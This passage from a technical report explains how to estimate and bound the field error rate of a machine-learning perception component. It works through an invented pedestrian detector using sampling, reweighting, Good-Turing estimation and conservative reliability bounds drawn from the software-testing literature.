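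A camera can cause the same confusion if a software update darkens its images. A classifier may then treat the darkening as an increase in night driving and give night-time test examples too much weight. Leest and colleagues propose reproducing the fault on the labelled test data, running the model again, and estimating the weights only from variables that the fault does not affect. Here, the team would darken its test recordings in the same way, rerun the detector, and estimate the share of night driving from the sun's position.

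This combination usually gave the lowest error in their experiments. Across twelve public datasets with simulated missing data, the average error in the F1 score was 4.8 points without correction, 4.0 with importance weighting, and 2.6 with the combined method. When the subscription model received outdated activity data, importance weighting raised the error from 11.4 to 17.0 points, while the combined method lowered it to 8.5. For a loan-default model with missing data, however, the F1 error was 3.4 points with the combined method and 2.9 without correction.

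All of these experiments used tabular data rather than images, and the faults were simulated. The main comparisons assumed that engineers had already identified each fault. The errors grew when Leest and colleagues left some of several simultaneous faults unidentified. In a twelve-week illustration with the subscription model, the combined method missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the share of customers who cancelled nearly doubled. The injected faults had not caused the drop, and the labels needed to detect it arrived 37 days later.

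## Checking the estimate against labelled field data

The 0.62% for the invented pedestrian detector is a prediction, because nobody has yet counted the detector's misses on the road. Once the cars are driving, in a pilot or after release, the team can draw a sample of field encounters, have people label them, and count the misses. This takes a lot of labels, but the count does not depend on the choice of cells or on whether night rain in the test set resembles night rain in the field.

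### Simple random sampling

A random sample of field encounters gives an unbiased estimate of the field error rate without weighting. At a rate of 0.62%, annotators have to label about 160 encounters for every miss they find.

Suppose the team labels the 2,000 field encounters it used to estimate the condition frequencies and finds 12 misses. The measured error rate is then 0.60%, with a 95% interval of 0.31% to 1.05%. This agrees with the prediction but is only weak evidence against the raw test-set error of 0.35%, at which 12 or more misses would occur about 5% of the time.

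The prediction also has a standard error, of 0.13 percentage points. The field sample's is 0.18, so the difference between them has a standard error of 0.22, and chance could explain a gap of up to about 0.43 points. Reducing the field sample's standard error to a tenth of the estimate would take about 16,000 labelled encounters, which would include about 100 misses, and more if many of the encounters come from the same drives.

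### Sampling likely errors and weighting back

The team can find more misses with the same number of labels by labelling more of the encounters where misses are likely. Suppose the cars upload 100,000 unlabelled encounters, 622 of which contain a miss. A program flags the 5,000 encounters in which the camera and the lidar disagreed, and these contain 400 of the misses. If the team labels 1,000 flagged encounters and 1,000 of the others, it should find about 82 misses, compared with about 12 if it labelled 2,000 encounters chosen at random.

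The raw error rate in this sample is 4.1%, nearly seven times the field rate. To correct it, the team divides each result by the encounter's probability of selection. Horvitz and Thompson published the general form of this estimator in 1952. With *N* for the number of encounters in the pool, *z* equal to 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and π for the probability that an encounter enters the sample:

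$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i \in \text{sample}} \frac{z_i}{\pi_i}$$

Each miss in the sample counts as 5 if the encounter was flagged, because flagged encounters have a one-in-five chance of selection, and as 95 if it was unflagged, because the chance is then one in 95. On average, the sample contains 80 flagged misses and about 2.3 unflagged ones, which with these weights add up to the correct total of 622.

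The estimate is unbiased because a miss with a one-in-95 chance of selection counts 95 times when selected, and so contributes one miss on average. It stays unbiased even if the flags are poor, as long as every encounter has some chance of selection. If the annotators saw only flagged encounters, the estimate would stay near 0.40% however many they labelled. The correction works like an importance weight, but the team sets the selection probabilities itself, so it does not have to estimate a density ratio.

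Finding nearly seven times as many misses reduces the standard error only slightly, from 0.18 percentage points to 0.15. The few unflagged misses cause most of the uncertainty, because each one adds almost 0.1 points to the estimate. The sample has about a 10% chance of containing no unflagged misses, which would again give an estimate near 0.40%. Labelling 460 flagged and 1,540 unflagged encounters would reduce the standard error to 0.13 points, the same as labelling 3,500 random encounters, but would find only about 40 misses. A team that wants examples for retraining should therefore label more flagged encounters than a team that wants the most precise error rate.

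### Operational sampling for neural networks

*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) proposed cross-entropy sampling, one of several methods researchers have tested for choosing which field inputs to label for a neural network. It selects a small sample that resembles the whole pool in the outputs of the network's last hidden layer. The method divides the output range of each neuron in that layer into 20 sections. It starts with 30 random inputs and adds five at a time, choosing from 300 random groups the one that brings the sample's distribution closest to the pool's. The estimated error rate is the unweighted share of errors in the sample.

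In 20 experiments with image classifiers and steering networks, the method needed about half as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. It needed only about 30% fewer labels for a digit classifier with 98.7% accuracy, the most accurate model tested.

Li and colleagues also tried grouping inputs by the network's confidence. They gave only 20% of the labels to the most confident 80% of inputs, so each error among those inputs counted sixteen times as much as an error in the less confident groups. For the 98.7% classifier, this cut the variance to a fifth of that of random sampling. But when they swapped the labels of two digits in the training data, the networks made confident mistakes, and the variance rose to about three or four times that of random sampling. Confidence is even less useful for finding missed pedestrians, because they get no score.

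Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, looked for errors deliberately using a method called DeepEST. It picks the first input at random, then makes 80% of its selections by following signs of likely error, such as low confidence or unusual neuron activity, and the rest at random. The random selections give every remaining input some chance of being selected, so dividing by the selection probability keeps the estimate unbiased.

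They tested it with 200 labels on five combinations of network and dataset, repeating each test 30 times. On one digit classifier with 98.7% accuracy, the version based on confidence found an average of 65 errors, while random sampling found fewer than three. A version that combined confidence with unusual neuron activity gave the best balance between finding errors and estimating accuracy. Its mean squared error was about an eighth of random sampling's on one digit classifier and a seventeenth on the other. On two of the other three combinations, however, its error was roughly 1.5 and 2 times as high as random sampling's.

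DeepSample, the 2024 study by Guerriero and colleagues, compared eight methods with budgets of 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 labels. It covered three image datasets with three classifiers each, plus two networks that predict steering angles. Most methods estimated accuracy about equally well, and only DeepEST and a two-stage method were clearly worse. The two-stage method's estimates were sometimes far off when it found an error on an input that had looked safe, because such an error counts many times over, as the unflagged miss that counts as 95 does in the example above.

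Stratified sampling, with groups based on signs of likely error, ranked among the best three methods for estimating accuracy in 22 of 24 comparisons, compared with 12 for simple random sampling. Cross-entropy sampling ranked first by root mean squared error for the steering networks in Guerriero and colleagues' own ranking, although they write that it never reached the top three.

The two studies may have reached different conclusions about DeepEST because errors were rarer in the 2021 study. Its digit classifiers were wrong about 1% of the time, while those in the 2024 study were wrong on 5% to 10% of inputs. DeepEST is designed for rare errors, so the 2021 result is closer to the invented detector's situation. But neither study tested a network with an error rate as low as 0.62%, or a detector that can miss an object altogether.

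Later studies extend this work. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) is a replication study on language models for code, and *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) examines selection methods under distribution shift.

### Combining human and machine labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a few human labels with many machine labels. For the invented detector, the machine labels could come from a model that is too slow to run in the car but can use the whole recording, including later frames in which the pedestrian is closer. This model judges all 100,000 encounters, and people label a random 2,000 of them. With ẑ for the machine's judgement and *n* for the number of human labels:

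$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \hat{z}_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (z_i - \hat{z}_i)$$

The first term is the error rate calculated from the machine labels, and the second corrects it by the average difference between human and machine labels. Suppose the machine recognises 500 of the 622 misses and wrongly reports another 200. The machine labels alone give an error rate of 0.70%, and the correction lowers this by 0.08 percentage points on average, to the correct 0.62%.

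The standard error is 0.13 percentage points, compared with 0.18 for the human labels alone. Random sampling would need about 3,800 human labels to reach the same precision. But if the machine wrongly reported 1,000 misses instead of 200, the standard error would rise to 0.24 points, and the human labels alone would give a more precise estimate. A later version by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic reduces this risk by giving the machine labels less weight when they are less informative. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) covers applying the method to several models together.

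Unbiasedness depends on how each method selects and weights its examples.

| Method | Selection and correction | Unbiased? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | Equal chance for every input | Yes |
| Stratified sampling | Random within groups, weighted by group size | Yes |
| Unequal-probability sampling | More likely errors have a higher chance; divide by that chance | Yes, if no input has zero chance |
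| DeepEST | Follows signs of error, with random selections mixed in; divide by the chance of selection | Yes |
| Cross-entropy sampling | Matches the pool's neuron outputs; no correction | Only if the match captures everything that affects errors |
| Prediction-powered inference | Machine labels for the pool, corrected with a random human-labelled sample | Yes |

The condition about inputs with zero chance of selection matters in practice. One method in DeepSample selects inputs in proportion to one minus the network's confidence, so it would never select an input with a confidence of exactly 100%. The estimate would omit any errors on such inputs.

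Unbiased methods can still give a misleading estimate from a single small sample. If a classifier is 99% accurate, a random sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of containing no errors, which would give an estimated accuracy of 100%.

### Finding the cause of a gap

Suppose the team labels a much larger random sample in the first winter and finds a field error rate of 0.97% instead of 0.62%. Sorting the encounters into cells shows where the difference comes from.

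| Cell | Predicted share | Observed share | Predicted error rate | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 62% | 52% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Day, rain | 8% | 8% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Night, dry | 25% | 30% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Night, rain | 5% | 10% | 4.0% | 4.0% |

With the new shares and the old error rates, the total would be 0.85%, an increase of 0.23 points. With the old shares and the new error rates, it would be 0.72%, an increase of 0.10 points. Together, these increases account for 0.33 points of the 0.35-point gap. The remaining 0.02 points arise because dry nights became both more common and more difficult.

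Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide such gaps with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result among its contributors. They calculate how much performance changes when each factor switches from its old to its new state, and average over every order in which the factors could switch. With only two factors, condition frequencies *q* and conditional error rates *p*, and with primes for the observed values, the result is

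$$\text{frequencies: } \sum_c (q'_c - q_c)\,\frac{p_c + p'_c}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{error rates: } \sum_c (p'_c - p_c)\,\frac{q_c + q'_c}{2}$$

The changed frequencies therefore account for 0.24 points of the gap and the changed error rates for 0.11.

The method can also divide a change in the frequencies among separate causes, such as driving later in the evening and a wetter season. This requires a causal graph, because the data alone may fit several explanations. If the fleet starts working later, for example, the share of night rain rises even if the weather at each hour stays the same. Comparing the frequencies of darkness and rain separately would attribute the change to both, while using a graph with an arrow from time of day to rain would attribute it to the schedule.

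Zhang and colleagues assume that the graph is correct and that every relevant variable is observed. An unlisted condition violates the second assumption and appears as a changed error rate in one of the listed cells. The higher error rate on dry nights could therefore have several causes. The team can start by running the current software on the old dry-night test recordings. If it now misses more than 1% of pedestrians, a software change explains at least part of the increase.

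If the old recordings still give 1%, the dry nights in the field probably differ from those in the test set. With the miss rates assumed earlier for lit streets (0.5%) and unlit roads (3%), an increase in unlit roads from 20% to 36% of dry-night encounters would be enough to explain the result. The team should look for a feature, such as poor lighting, that is more common among missed pedestrians than detected ones, since a feature that is common among the misses may be just as common among the detections. If a feature explains the difference, it should become a separate cell.

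This diagnosis requires a large labelled sample. Even if the predicted 1.0% were exact, the team would need about 5,400 dry-night encounters for an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 1.4%. The sample of 2,000 field encounters contains only about 500. Changes in condition frequencies are much easier to detect, because every encounter provides information about them, whether or not the detector missed anyone.

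### The Windows precedent

Microsoft faced the same problem with ordinary software. *Characterizing the Differences Between Pre- and Post- Release Versions of Software* (Li, Kivett et al., 2011) compared failures on 1.4 million machines running the released version of Windows 7 with failures on 24,000 and 34,000 machines running two earlier test versions. The study measured application crashes, application hangs and system crashes in the first seven hours of active use.

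Even after allowing for bug fixes, predictions from the two test versions were wrong by about 36% and 89%, averaged over the three kinds of failure. Users of the test versions ran more applications than ordinary users, and machines that ran more applications failed more often. The two groups also differed in language region, in the share of 64-bit machines, and in whether the manufacturer had installed Windows.

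The Windows team removed machines with manufacturer-installed Windows, because this group did not properly exist before release. It sorted the rest into ten clusters by their other characteristics, then resampled the test machines so that each cluster had the same share as after release. This is the weighted sum with clusters in place of cells. The adjustment reduced the prediction errors by about 78% and 51%, leaving errors of roughly 8% and 44%. With more than ten clusters, some contained no machines, and adding more characteristics did not improve the predictions.

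These results probably overstate how well the method works before release. The team took the cluster shares from machines already running the released version, but before release it would have had to predict them. It also chose the number of characteristics by checking which number improved the predictions. The study still shows that matching the usage profile can remove much of the error in a prediction, though a large error can remain.

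### Errors that leave no trace

Windows can record a crash or a hang automatically, but a detector that misses a pedestrian leaves no record of the error. Hard braking, a driver taking over or a collision may reveal a miss, but most misses lead to none of these. Only three of the 35 test misses involved a pedestrian in the car's path. If the team counted only misses that led to an emergency, it would greatly underestimate the error rate.

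The cars must therefore save random stretches of raw sensor data so that annotators can search them for pedestrians. Later frames often help, because a pedestrian the detector missed at 40 metres may be obvious at 15. Annotators should also review stretches in which no sensor reported anyone.

Annotators also miss people. If two of them review the same recordings independently, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many of the component's misses both overlooked. Suppose one finds 10 misses and the other finds 9, with 8 in common. The estimated total is 10 × 9 / 8, or about 11.3, slightly more than the 11 they found together. But if both tend to overlook people in dark clothing, their findings are not independent and the estimate is too low.

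### Monitoring after release

The team can monitor condition frequencies without labelling misses. Each month, it can combine time, location and weather records for the encounters, recalculate the cell shares and multiply them by the existing error rates. Comparing each month with the same month of the previous year helps separate lasting changes from seasonal ones. The cars that upload data also need to be representative of the fleet. The Windows data, for example, excluded many large organisations because their policies did not allow them to send data.

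An alarm should depend on how much a change affects the estimated error rate. If five percentage points of encounters moved from dry days to rainy days, the estimate would rise by 0.02 points. If they moved from dry days to rainy nights, it would rise by 0.19 points. A statistical test of the shares alone could raise the same alarm in both cases.

Monitoring the error rates themselves requires a steady supply of labelled field data. If the team labels 200 random encounters a month, it should find about seven misses in six months at the predicted rate. It could raise an alarm if the count reaches 13, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time if the predicted rate were correct. If the field error rate doubled, the count would reach 13 within six months only about 72% of the time.

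Methods that need few or no new labels could provide earlier warnings. In *Not Your Grandfather's Test Set*, Taskazan, Navratil and colleagues (2020) predict accuracy from the model's confidence, much as the PAPE method does. They group labelled examples by confidence and add new labels first in the groups where the outcomes vary most. On clothing images and two sets of customer data, they report needing 80% to 100% fewer labels for the same accuracy. However, they created changes in the data by altering the mix of two known groups, which is easier to correct for than a new condition that makes the model fail.

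*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) addresses the case where nobody can observe the right answers after deployment. Its estimator uses only the trained detector, the data from its training stage and unlabelled radar echoes from the field. For the invented pedestrian detector, a warning from such a method would be a reason to label more encounters from the affected weeks.

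## When the operating domain is poorly described

A labelled random sample from the field includes errors in every condition the cars meet, even those nobody has listed. Before release, a team seldom has such a sample, so it depends on its description of the operating domain. The field error rate of 0.62% for the hypothetical pedestrian detector assumes an unusually good description, with measurable boundaries, test data in every cell and a known frequency for each cell. The table shows how four defects in the description would affect that figure.

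| Defect | Example | Possible field error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vague boundary | The ODD excludes "heavy rain" without giving a rate | 0.55% to 0.62% |
| Condition missing from the list | Fog, in 0.5% of encounters, counts as dry weather | 0.62% to 1.12% |
| Listed condition without test data | Snow, in 2% of encounters | 0.61% to 2.61% |
| Frequencies known only as ranges | Night rain makes up 3% to 8% of encounters, and the other shares are equally vague | 0.50% to 0.77% |

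### Boundaries without numbers

Suppose the ODD excludes heavy rain, and that the 5% of encounters in night rain divide as follows.

| Rainfall at night | Share of field encounters | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 mm per hour | 4.0% | 3% |
| 4 to 8 mm per hour | 0.8% | 7% |
| Above 8 mm per hour | 0.2% | 12% |

Together these give the 4% error rate used so far. If the cars stop driving at night once rainfall exceeds 4 mm per hour, the field error rate falls to 0.55%. If they stop at 8 mm, it is 0.60%, and if they never stop, it is 0.62%. An analyst who takes "heavy" to mean 4 mm when the software uses 8 mm will therefore report 0.55% instead of 0.60%.

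A rainfall threshold also needs a measuring period. Four millimetres of rain in an hour could all fall in ten minutes, at a rate of 24 mm per hour, and the detector would then have to work at that rate rather than at the hourly average.

*State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues, 2023) calls for triggering conditions to have units, boundary values and statistics on how often they occur, and identifies dependencies between conditions as a further challenge. The published ODD taxonomies name conditions, but users have to add the frequencies. A usable entry for night rain might define the condition by the sun's angle below the horizon and at least 0.2 mm of rain in the past ten minutes at the nearest gauge, then give its share of encounters (3% to 8%) and the number of test encounters (100). Work from 2026 supplies parts of such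 an entry. The CUBICS method of Herd and colleagues attaches an uncertainty to each frequency, and blind-spot mass, a measure described below, combines frequencies with the number of examples.

### Exposure that no test covers

Let *u* be the share of field encounters that resemble nothing in the test data, and *L* the profile-weighted error over the tested cells. If nobody knows how the detector performs in the untested share, its error rate there could be anything from 0 to 100%. The field error rate θ then lies between two limits:

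$$(1-u)\,L \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; (1-u)\,L + u$$

The invented detector's estimated error rate of 0.62% becomes a range of 0.62% to 1.12% if 0.5% of encounters are untested, and 0.61% to 2.61% if 2% are untested. The upper limit rises by almost the whole untested share. Even if its figures for the tested cells were exact, the team would have to show that less than 0.38% of encounters are untested to guarantee a field error rate below 1% in this way.

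The team can narrow the range by assuming a limit on the error rate in untested conditions. If the detector did no worse in them than in night rain, the untested 2% of encounters would raise the upper limit only to 0.69%. But this assumption needs evidence. Sahu and Carlan's stop-sign component missed 32.6% of signs in synthetic snow, almost ten times its rate on the initial test set. At that error rate, the untested 2% would raise the total error rate to 1.26%.

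A few tests can greatly reduce the uncertainty about a condition that is on the list. If snow makes up 2% of encounters and the team has no snow data, snow could add up to 2 percentage points to the field error rate. After 30 independent encounters in snow without a miss, the 95% upper limit on the error rate in snow is 9.5%. At that limit, snow would add 0.19 points.

A condition missing from the list is harder to deal with because the team doesn't know *u*. Foggy daytime encounters without rain go into the "day, dry" cell, and the four shares still add up to 100%. To find such encounters, annotators can review a random sample from the field and mark any that resemble nothing in the test data. If they mark 10 of the team's 2,000 field encounters, *u* is about 0.5%, with a 95% interval of 0.24% to 0.92%. At the upper end, the field error rate could be as high as 1.54%.

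### Good-Turing estimation

Suppose that two of the ten marked encounters took place in fog and that each of the other eight was the only one of its kind, such as a man carrying a mattress. The team then records test data for all nine kinds. Some field encounters will still resemble nothing in the test data, and the Good-Turing estimator, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, gives their share. With *f*<sub>1</sub> for the number of kinds that appear exactly once in a sample of *n*:

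$$\hat{u} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Here *f*<sub>1</sub> excludes kinds already in the original test data, so the estimate is 8/2,000, or 0.4%. When each encounter is removed in turn, its kind is missing from both the other 1,999 encounters and the test data in exactly eight cases, so about eight in 2,000 further encounters should also be of a new kind.

Adding nine kinds of situation to the tests would reduce the untested share only from about 0.5% to about 0.4%. When most of the new kinds in a sample occur only once, many more kinds probably remain unseen. The 0.4% estimate has a standard error of about 0.16 percentage points, so the remaining share could plausibly be from 0.1% to 0.7%. *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (2021) derives the largest mean-squared error that the estimator can have for a given sample size and number of possible kinds.

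The estimator has several limits:

- It assumes independent encounters. If all eight one-offs came from a single street festival, they would reveal little about the rest of the year.
- It applies to the mix from which the sample came. Counting one-offs in the test set would estimate how often the data collectors find something new, rather than how often the cars do.
- It gives the probability of new kinds but not the error rate in them.
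- It depends on how finely the annotators distinguish one kind from another.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows that the choice of categories can determine the result. It defines blind-spot mass as the share of exposure in combinations of conditions with fewer than a chosen number of examples. Claiming an error rate below 1% requires at least 299 test encounters. For the invented detector, only night rain has fewer, so the blind-spot mass at that threshold is night rain's share of exposure, 5%.

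Pal and colleagues applied the measure to recordings from motion sensors that people wore during everyday activities. In a public dataset, classifying by activity alone gave 14 states. Adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and then adding the intensity of movement gave 78. At each step, more exposure fell in states with few examples. With still finer categories, about 95% of exposure fell in states with fewer than five examples. They found a similar share when they sorted 275 hospital admissions by diagnosis code.

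The 95% figure depends largely on the categories, because fine enough categories would put every recording in its own state. Pal and colleagues also used observed shares as probabilities in their results, so states that never appeared have a probability of zero. Their figure therefore measures how thinly the data cover the states that did appear. A team can use it to plan data collection, but should fix the categories beforehand, based on what affects the component.

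Repeated checking is another problem, because a team that recalculates the Good-Turing estimate after every batch and stops testing as soon as it looks low enough will tend to stop after a lucky run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound that stays valid however often the team checks it. The method works like a bet against each candidate value of the unseen probability. The stake grows after each test that reveals nothing new and shrinks after each test that reveals something new. Once the stake is large enough, the team can rule that value out.

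Their bound concerns new kinds of failure rather than new conditions. This suits safety work, because an unfamiliar condition does no harm if the detector still works in it. On records of AI coding agents, the bound was tighter than one based on the Good-Turing estimator, even without a correction for repeated checks. An extension covers tests whose mix of inputs differs from the field's in a known way. The basic method needs independent inputs from a fixed field distribution, and people or software must decide whether two failures are of the same kind. Independence is the difficult requirement to meet for a pedestrian detector.

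### The heavy-tail argument

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) argued that rare, unlisted situations could dominate the risk of automated driving. As an illustration, he assumed that a car meets an unsafe surprise every million miles on average, and compared two ways that rate could arise.

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
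| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen in 1 billion test miles | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Effect of fixing every kind seen | With luck, removes all surprises | One surprise every 1.01 million miles |

In the second case, which has a heavy tail, each kind of surprise is extremely rare, but there are so many kinds that their combined risk is large. After a billion miles and about a thousand fixes, the car would be only 1% better.

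A heavy tail mainly undermines the list of conditions, because no table of cells could include most of the kinds that matter. The overall rate is no harder to measure, since in both cases a billion miles would produce about 1,000 surprises, enough to estimate their rate to within a few per cent. The Good-Turing estimator can help to distinguish the two cases because it uses the number of kinds that appear exactly once. There would be hardly any in the first case but about 990 in the second, from which the estimator would correctly predict about one new kind every million miles.

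Koopman's numbers are hypothetical, and his slide on the real world puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". The abstract posted with *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) says only that such a distribution could make acceptable safety impossible to reach by driving the cars and fixing failures as they occur. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) applies the argument to ISO 21448, whose workflow gradually expands a catalogue of triggering conditions. With a heavy tail, finding enough of the unknown conditions might cost too much, even if all the evidence about known hazards looked good. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) also objects that industry safety standards emphasise specifically identified hazards, although a car without a human driver operates in an open world.

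A later essay by Koopman, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, gives examples that show why lists tend to be incomplete. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. A rare situation can also be a new combination of ordinary things. A car stopped at a sign on a fixed pole should move on once a pedestrian who was leaning on the pole has crossed, but it has to wait if a construction worker is holding the pole. A test set could contain plenty of pedestrians, poles and stop signs without including this combination.

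### Restricting, detecting and collecting

One response is to restrict the ODD. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence*, point to vehicles with limited tasks in protected environments, such as a self-moving crane in a factory or a heavy truck in an open-cast mine. Such vehicles may still have extreme safety requirements, but their simpler environments make them easier to develop and assess. The benefit of excluding a listed condition is easy to calculate. If the cars with the invented detector never drove in night rain, the field error rate would fall to 0.44%. Nobody can calculate the benefit for unlisted conditions, though a service with fewer streets and shorter hours should encounter fewer of them.

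A restriction works only if the car can detect when it is leaving its ODD. Suppose 2% of encounters are untested, and a monitor detects 90% of these in time for the car to respond safely. The upper limit on the field error rate then falls from 2.61% to 0.81%. But the 90% is hard to establish, because the monitor has to detect conditions that its designers did not think of. The designers could withhold all fog data during development, test whether the monitor detects fog, and repeat this with other conditions. These tests support the 90% figure only if the unknown conditions resemble the withheld ones.

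Koopman warns that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, so they may not request help when they need it. Robotaxi companies use remote human assistants for such situations, who can resolve problems such as a blocked lane. But an assistant may need tens of seconds to understand the scene, and an encounter with a pedestrian in the running example lasts four seconds, which is too short for an assistant to make up for a missed detection.

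Another response is to collect data until new conditions become rare. How long this takes depends on how heavy the tail of rare conditions is. If engineers could fix every kind of surprise the first time it appeared, halving the rate of surprises would take about 69 million miles with Koopman's 100 kinds and 69 billion miles with his 100,000. Retraining may also fail to fix a problem. Koopman cites a March 2026 press report about a school district that tried without success to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He thinks data collection is unlikely to solve the heavy-tail problem in the foreseeable future. He adds that safety requires catching only enough rare situations to make the remaining risk acceptable.

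### Carrying ranges of frequencies through

A team that knows each cell's share only as a range can find the highest and lowest weighted error over all mixes consistent with those ranges. With *q* for a cell's share, *p* for its error rate, and *a* and *b* for the limits of its share, the problem is

$$\text{maximise or minimise } \sum_c q_c\, p_c \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_c \le q_c \le b_c, \quad \sum_c q_c = 1$$

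This is a linear programme, meaning that the quantity being optimised and all the constraints are linear. The constraints here are simple enough that the team can solve it by hand.

| Cell | Error rate | Range for the share | Mix with the lowest error | Mix with the highest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 0.2% | 55% to 70% | 70% | 55% |
| Day, rain | 0.6% | 5% to 12% | 7% | 7% |
| Night, dry | 1.0% | 20% to 30% | 20% | 30% |
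| Night, rain | 4.0% | 3% to 8% | 3% | 8% |
| Weighted error | | | 0.50% | 0.77% |

The team starts with every share at its lower limit, which accounts for 83% of encounters. To find the highest overall error rate, it assigns the remaining 17 percentage points to the cells with the highest error rates first. Night rain gets five points, which brings it to its upper limit, dry nights get ten, and rainy days get the last two. To find the lowest overall error rate, the team starts with the cells that have the lowest error rates. Setting every share to its upper limit would give an error rate of 0.83%, but those shares add up to 120%, so no real mix could produce it.

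Additional facts narrow the range. If the team knows from its logs that exactly 30% of encounters happen at night, the range becomes 0.55% to 0.73%. The team can treat untested conditions as a fifth cell with an assumed error rate of 100%. If that cell's share could be up to 2%, the highest possible error rises from 0.77% to 2.76%, so testing the unknown conditions would help more than refining the shares of the four known cells.

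These limits assume that the error rates are exact. If each error rate were at the upper end of its 95% interval, the worst mix of the four tested cells would have an error rate of about 1.6%. This figure is very cautious, because all four rates are unlikely to be so far above their estimates at once.

A team without ranges can ask how badly the detector could perform in any part of its current exposure above a minimum size. Statisticians call the worst such part the worst-case subpopulation. In the invented example, the worst tenth of encounters consists of all those in night rain (5% of encounters) and an equal number from dry nights, and its average error rate is 2.5%. If the error rate within each cell is the same everywhere, no district, season or work shift that accounts for at least a tenth of current encounters can have a higher error rate. Without that assumption, the limit rises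 to 6.2%, because a tenth of the encounters could contain every miss. The method covers new mixes of familiar conditions, but not conditions absent from current exposure.

### Conservative bounds from software reliability

Software engineers have long needed to transfer a reliability figure from one operational profile to another. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, starts from a program with *N* faults that has undergone *T* tests, with engineers correcting each fault as soon as it causes a failure. A fault that causes frequent failures has probably been found by then, and a fault that seldom causes one adds little risk. The worst case lies in between, and the probability of failure on the next test is below

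$$\frac{N}{e\,T}$$

where *e* is about 2.718. To adapt the bound to a new profile, Bishop compares how often each segment of code runs under the old and new profiles. He averages these ratios, weighted by the segments' lengths, to obtain a scale factor. In one small example, testing sends 99% of runs down one of two equally long branches, while use divides them equally. The bound then rises by a factor of 17, almost entirely because of the neglected branch.

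Bishop evaluated the method on a program that decides when to shut down a nuclear reactor. When the test inputs clustered around central values and the operational inputs around extreme ones, the measured execution rates gave a scale factor of 346 for the failure-rate bound. His upper limit on this factor, for any change of profile, was 1,059. When the test inputs were uniformly distributed, switching to either of the other two profiles raised the bound by at most 21%. The failure rates calculated for the program's 12 known faults stayed within the rescaled bounds.

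Neural networks do not satisfy Bishop's assumptions. He assumes that each fault sits in one segment of code and causes failures in proportion to how often that segment runs. A typical neural network runs nearly the same code on every image, by day or by night, so its scale factor would stay close to 1. Yet the hypothetical detector's error rate rises from 0.35% to 0.62% when the mix of operating conditions changes. Bishop also assumes that removing one fault leaves the others unchanged, but retraining a network can change its behaviour on any input.

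Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, use classes of input instead of code, which suits a detector better. They consider a system that has passed all its tests, such as a reactor protection system, and ask how high its failure probability could be under a different profile. If class *c* has *n* tests and failure probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in that class is approximately exp(−*np*). At confidence 1 − α, the failure probabilities must therefore satisfy

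$$\sum_c n_c\, p_c \le \ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

The overall failure probability is highest if all failures occur in the class with the largest ratio of operational share *q* to number of tests. This gives the bound

$$\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} \times \max_c \frac{q_c}{n_c}$$

Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 failure-free tests in five classes. If the test and operational profiles match, the failure probability is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. But one class has only six tests, and if its share of use is 10.2% instead of 0.2%, the bound rises to 4%. With 300 extra tests in that class, an error of ten percentage points in any one share would only slightly more than double the original bound, and with 300 extra tests in every class, it would not raise the bound. They also show that an older formula by Ehrenberger gives only 0.2% for the changed profile, about a twentieth of the correct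 bound.

If the invented detector had missed nobody in its 10,000 test encounters, the 95% bound would be 0.03% for the test mix and 0.15% for the field mix. The field bound is higher by a factor equal to the largest importance weight, which is five because night rain is five times as common in the field as in the test data. If night rain could make up as much as 8% of field encounters, the bound would rise to 0.24%.

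The main obstacle to using Bishop and Povyakalo's method here is that it requires a test without failures. The detector missed 35 pedestrians, and few perception components pass a large test without an error. For components with failures, a team can instead combine upper limits on the error rates with the linear programme. The method also assumes that tests are independent and that every failure is reliably recognised. Tests of a reactor protection system are independent because the system normally resets after each shutdown. Encounters from one drive are not, because they share the same conditions, and annotators overlook some pedestrians. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, derive conservative bounds that account for the assessor's doubts about independence, but these bounds also require tests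 without failures.

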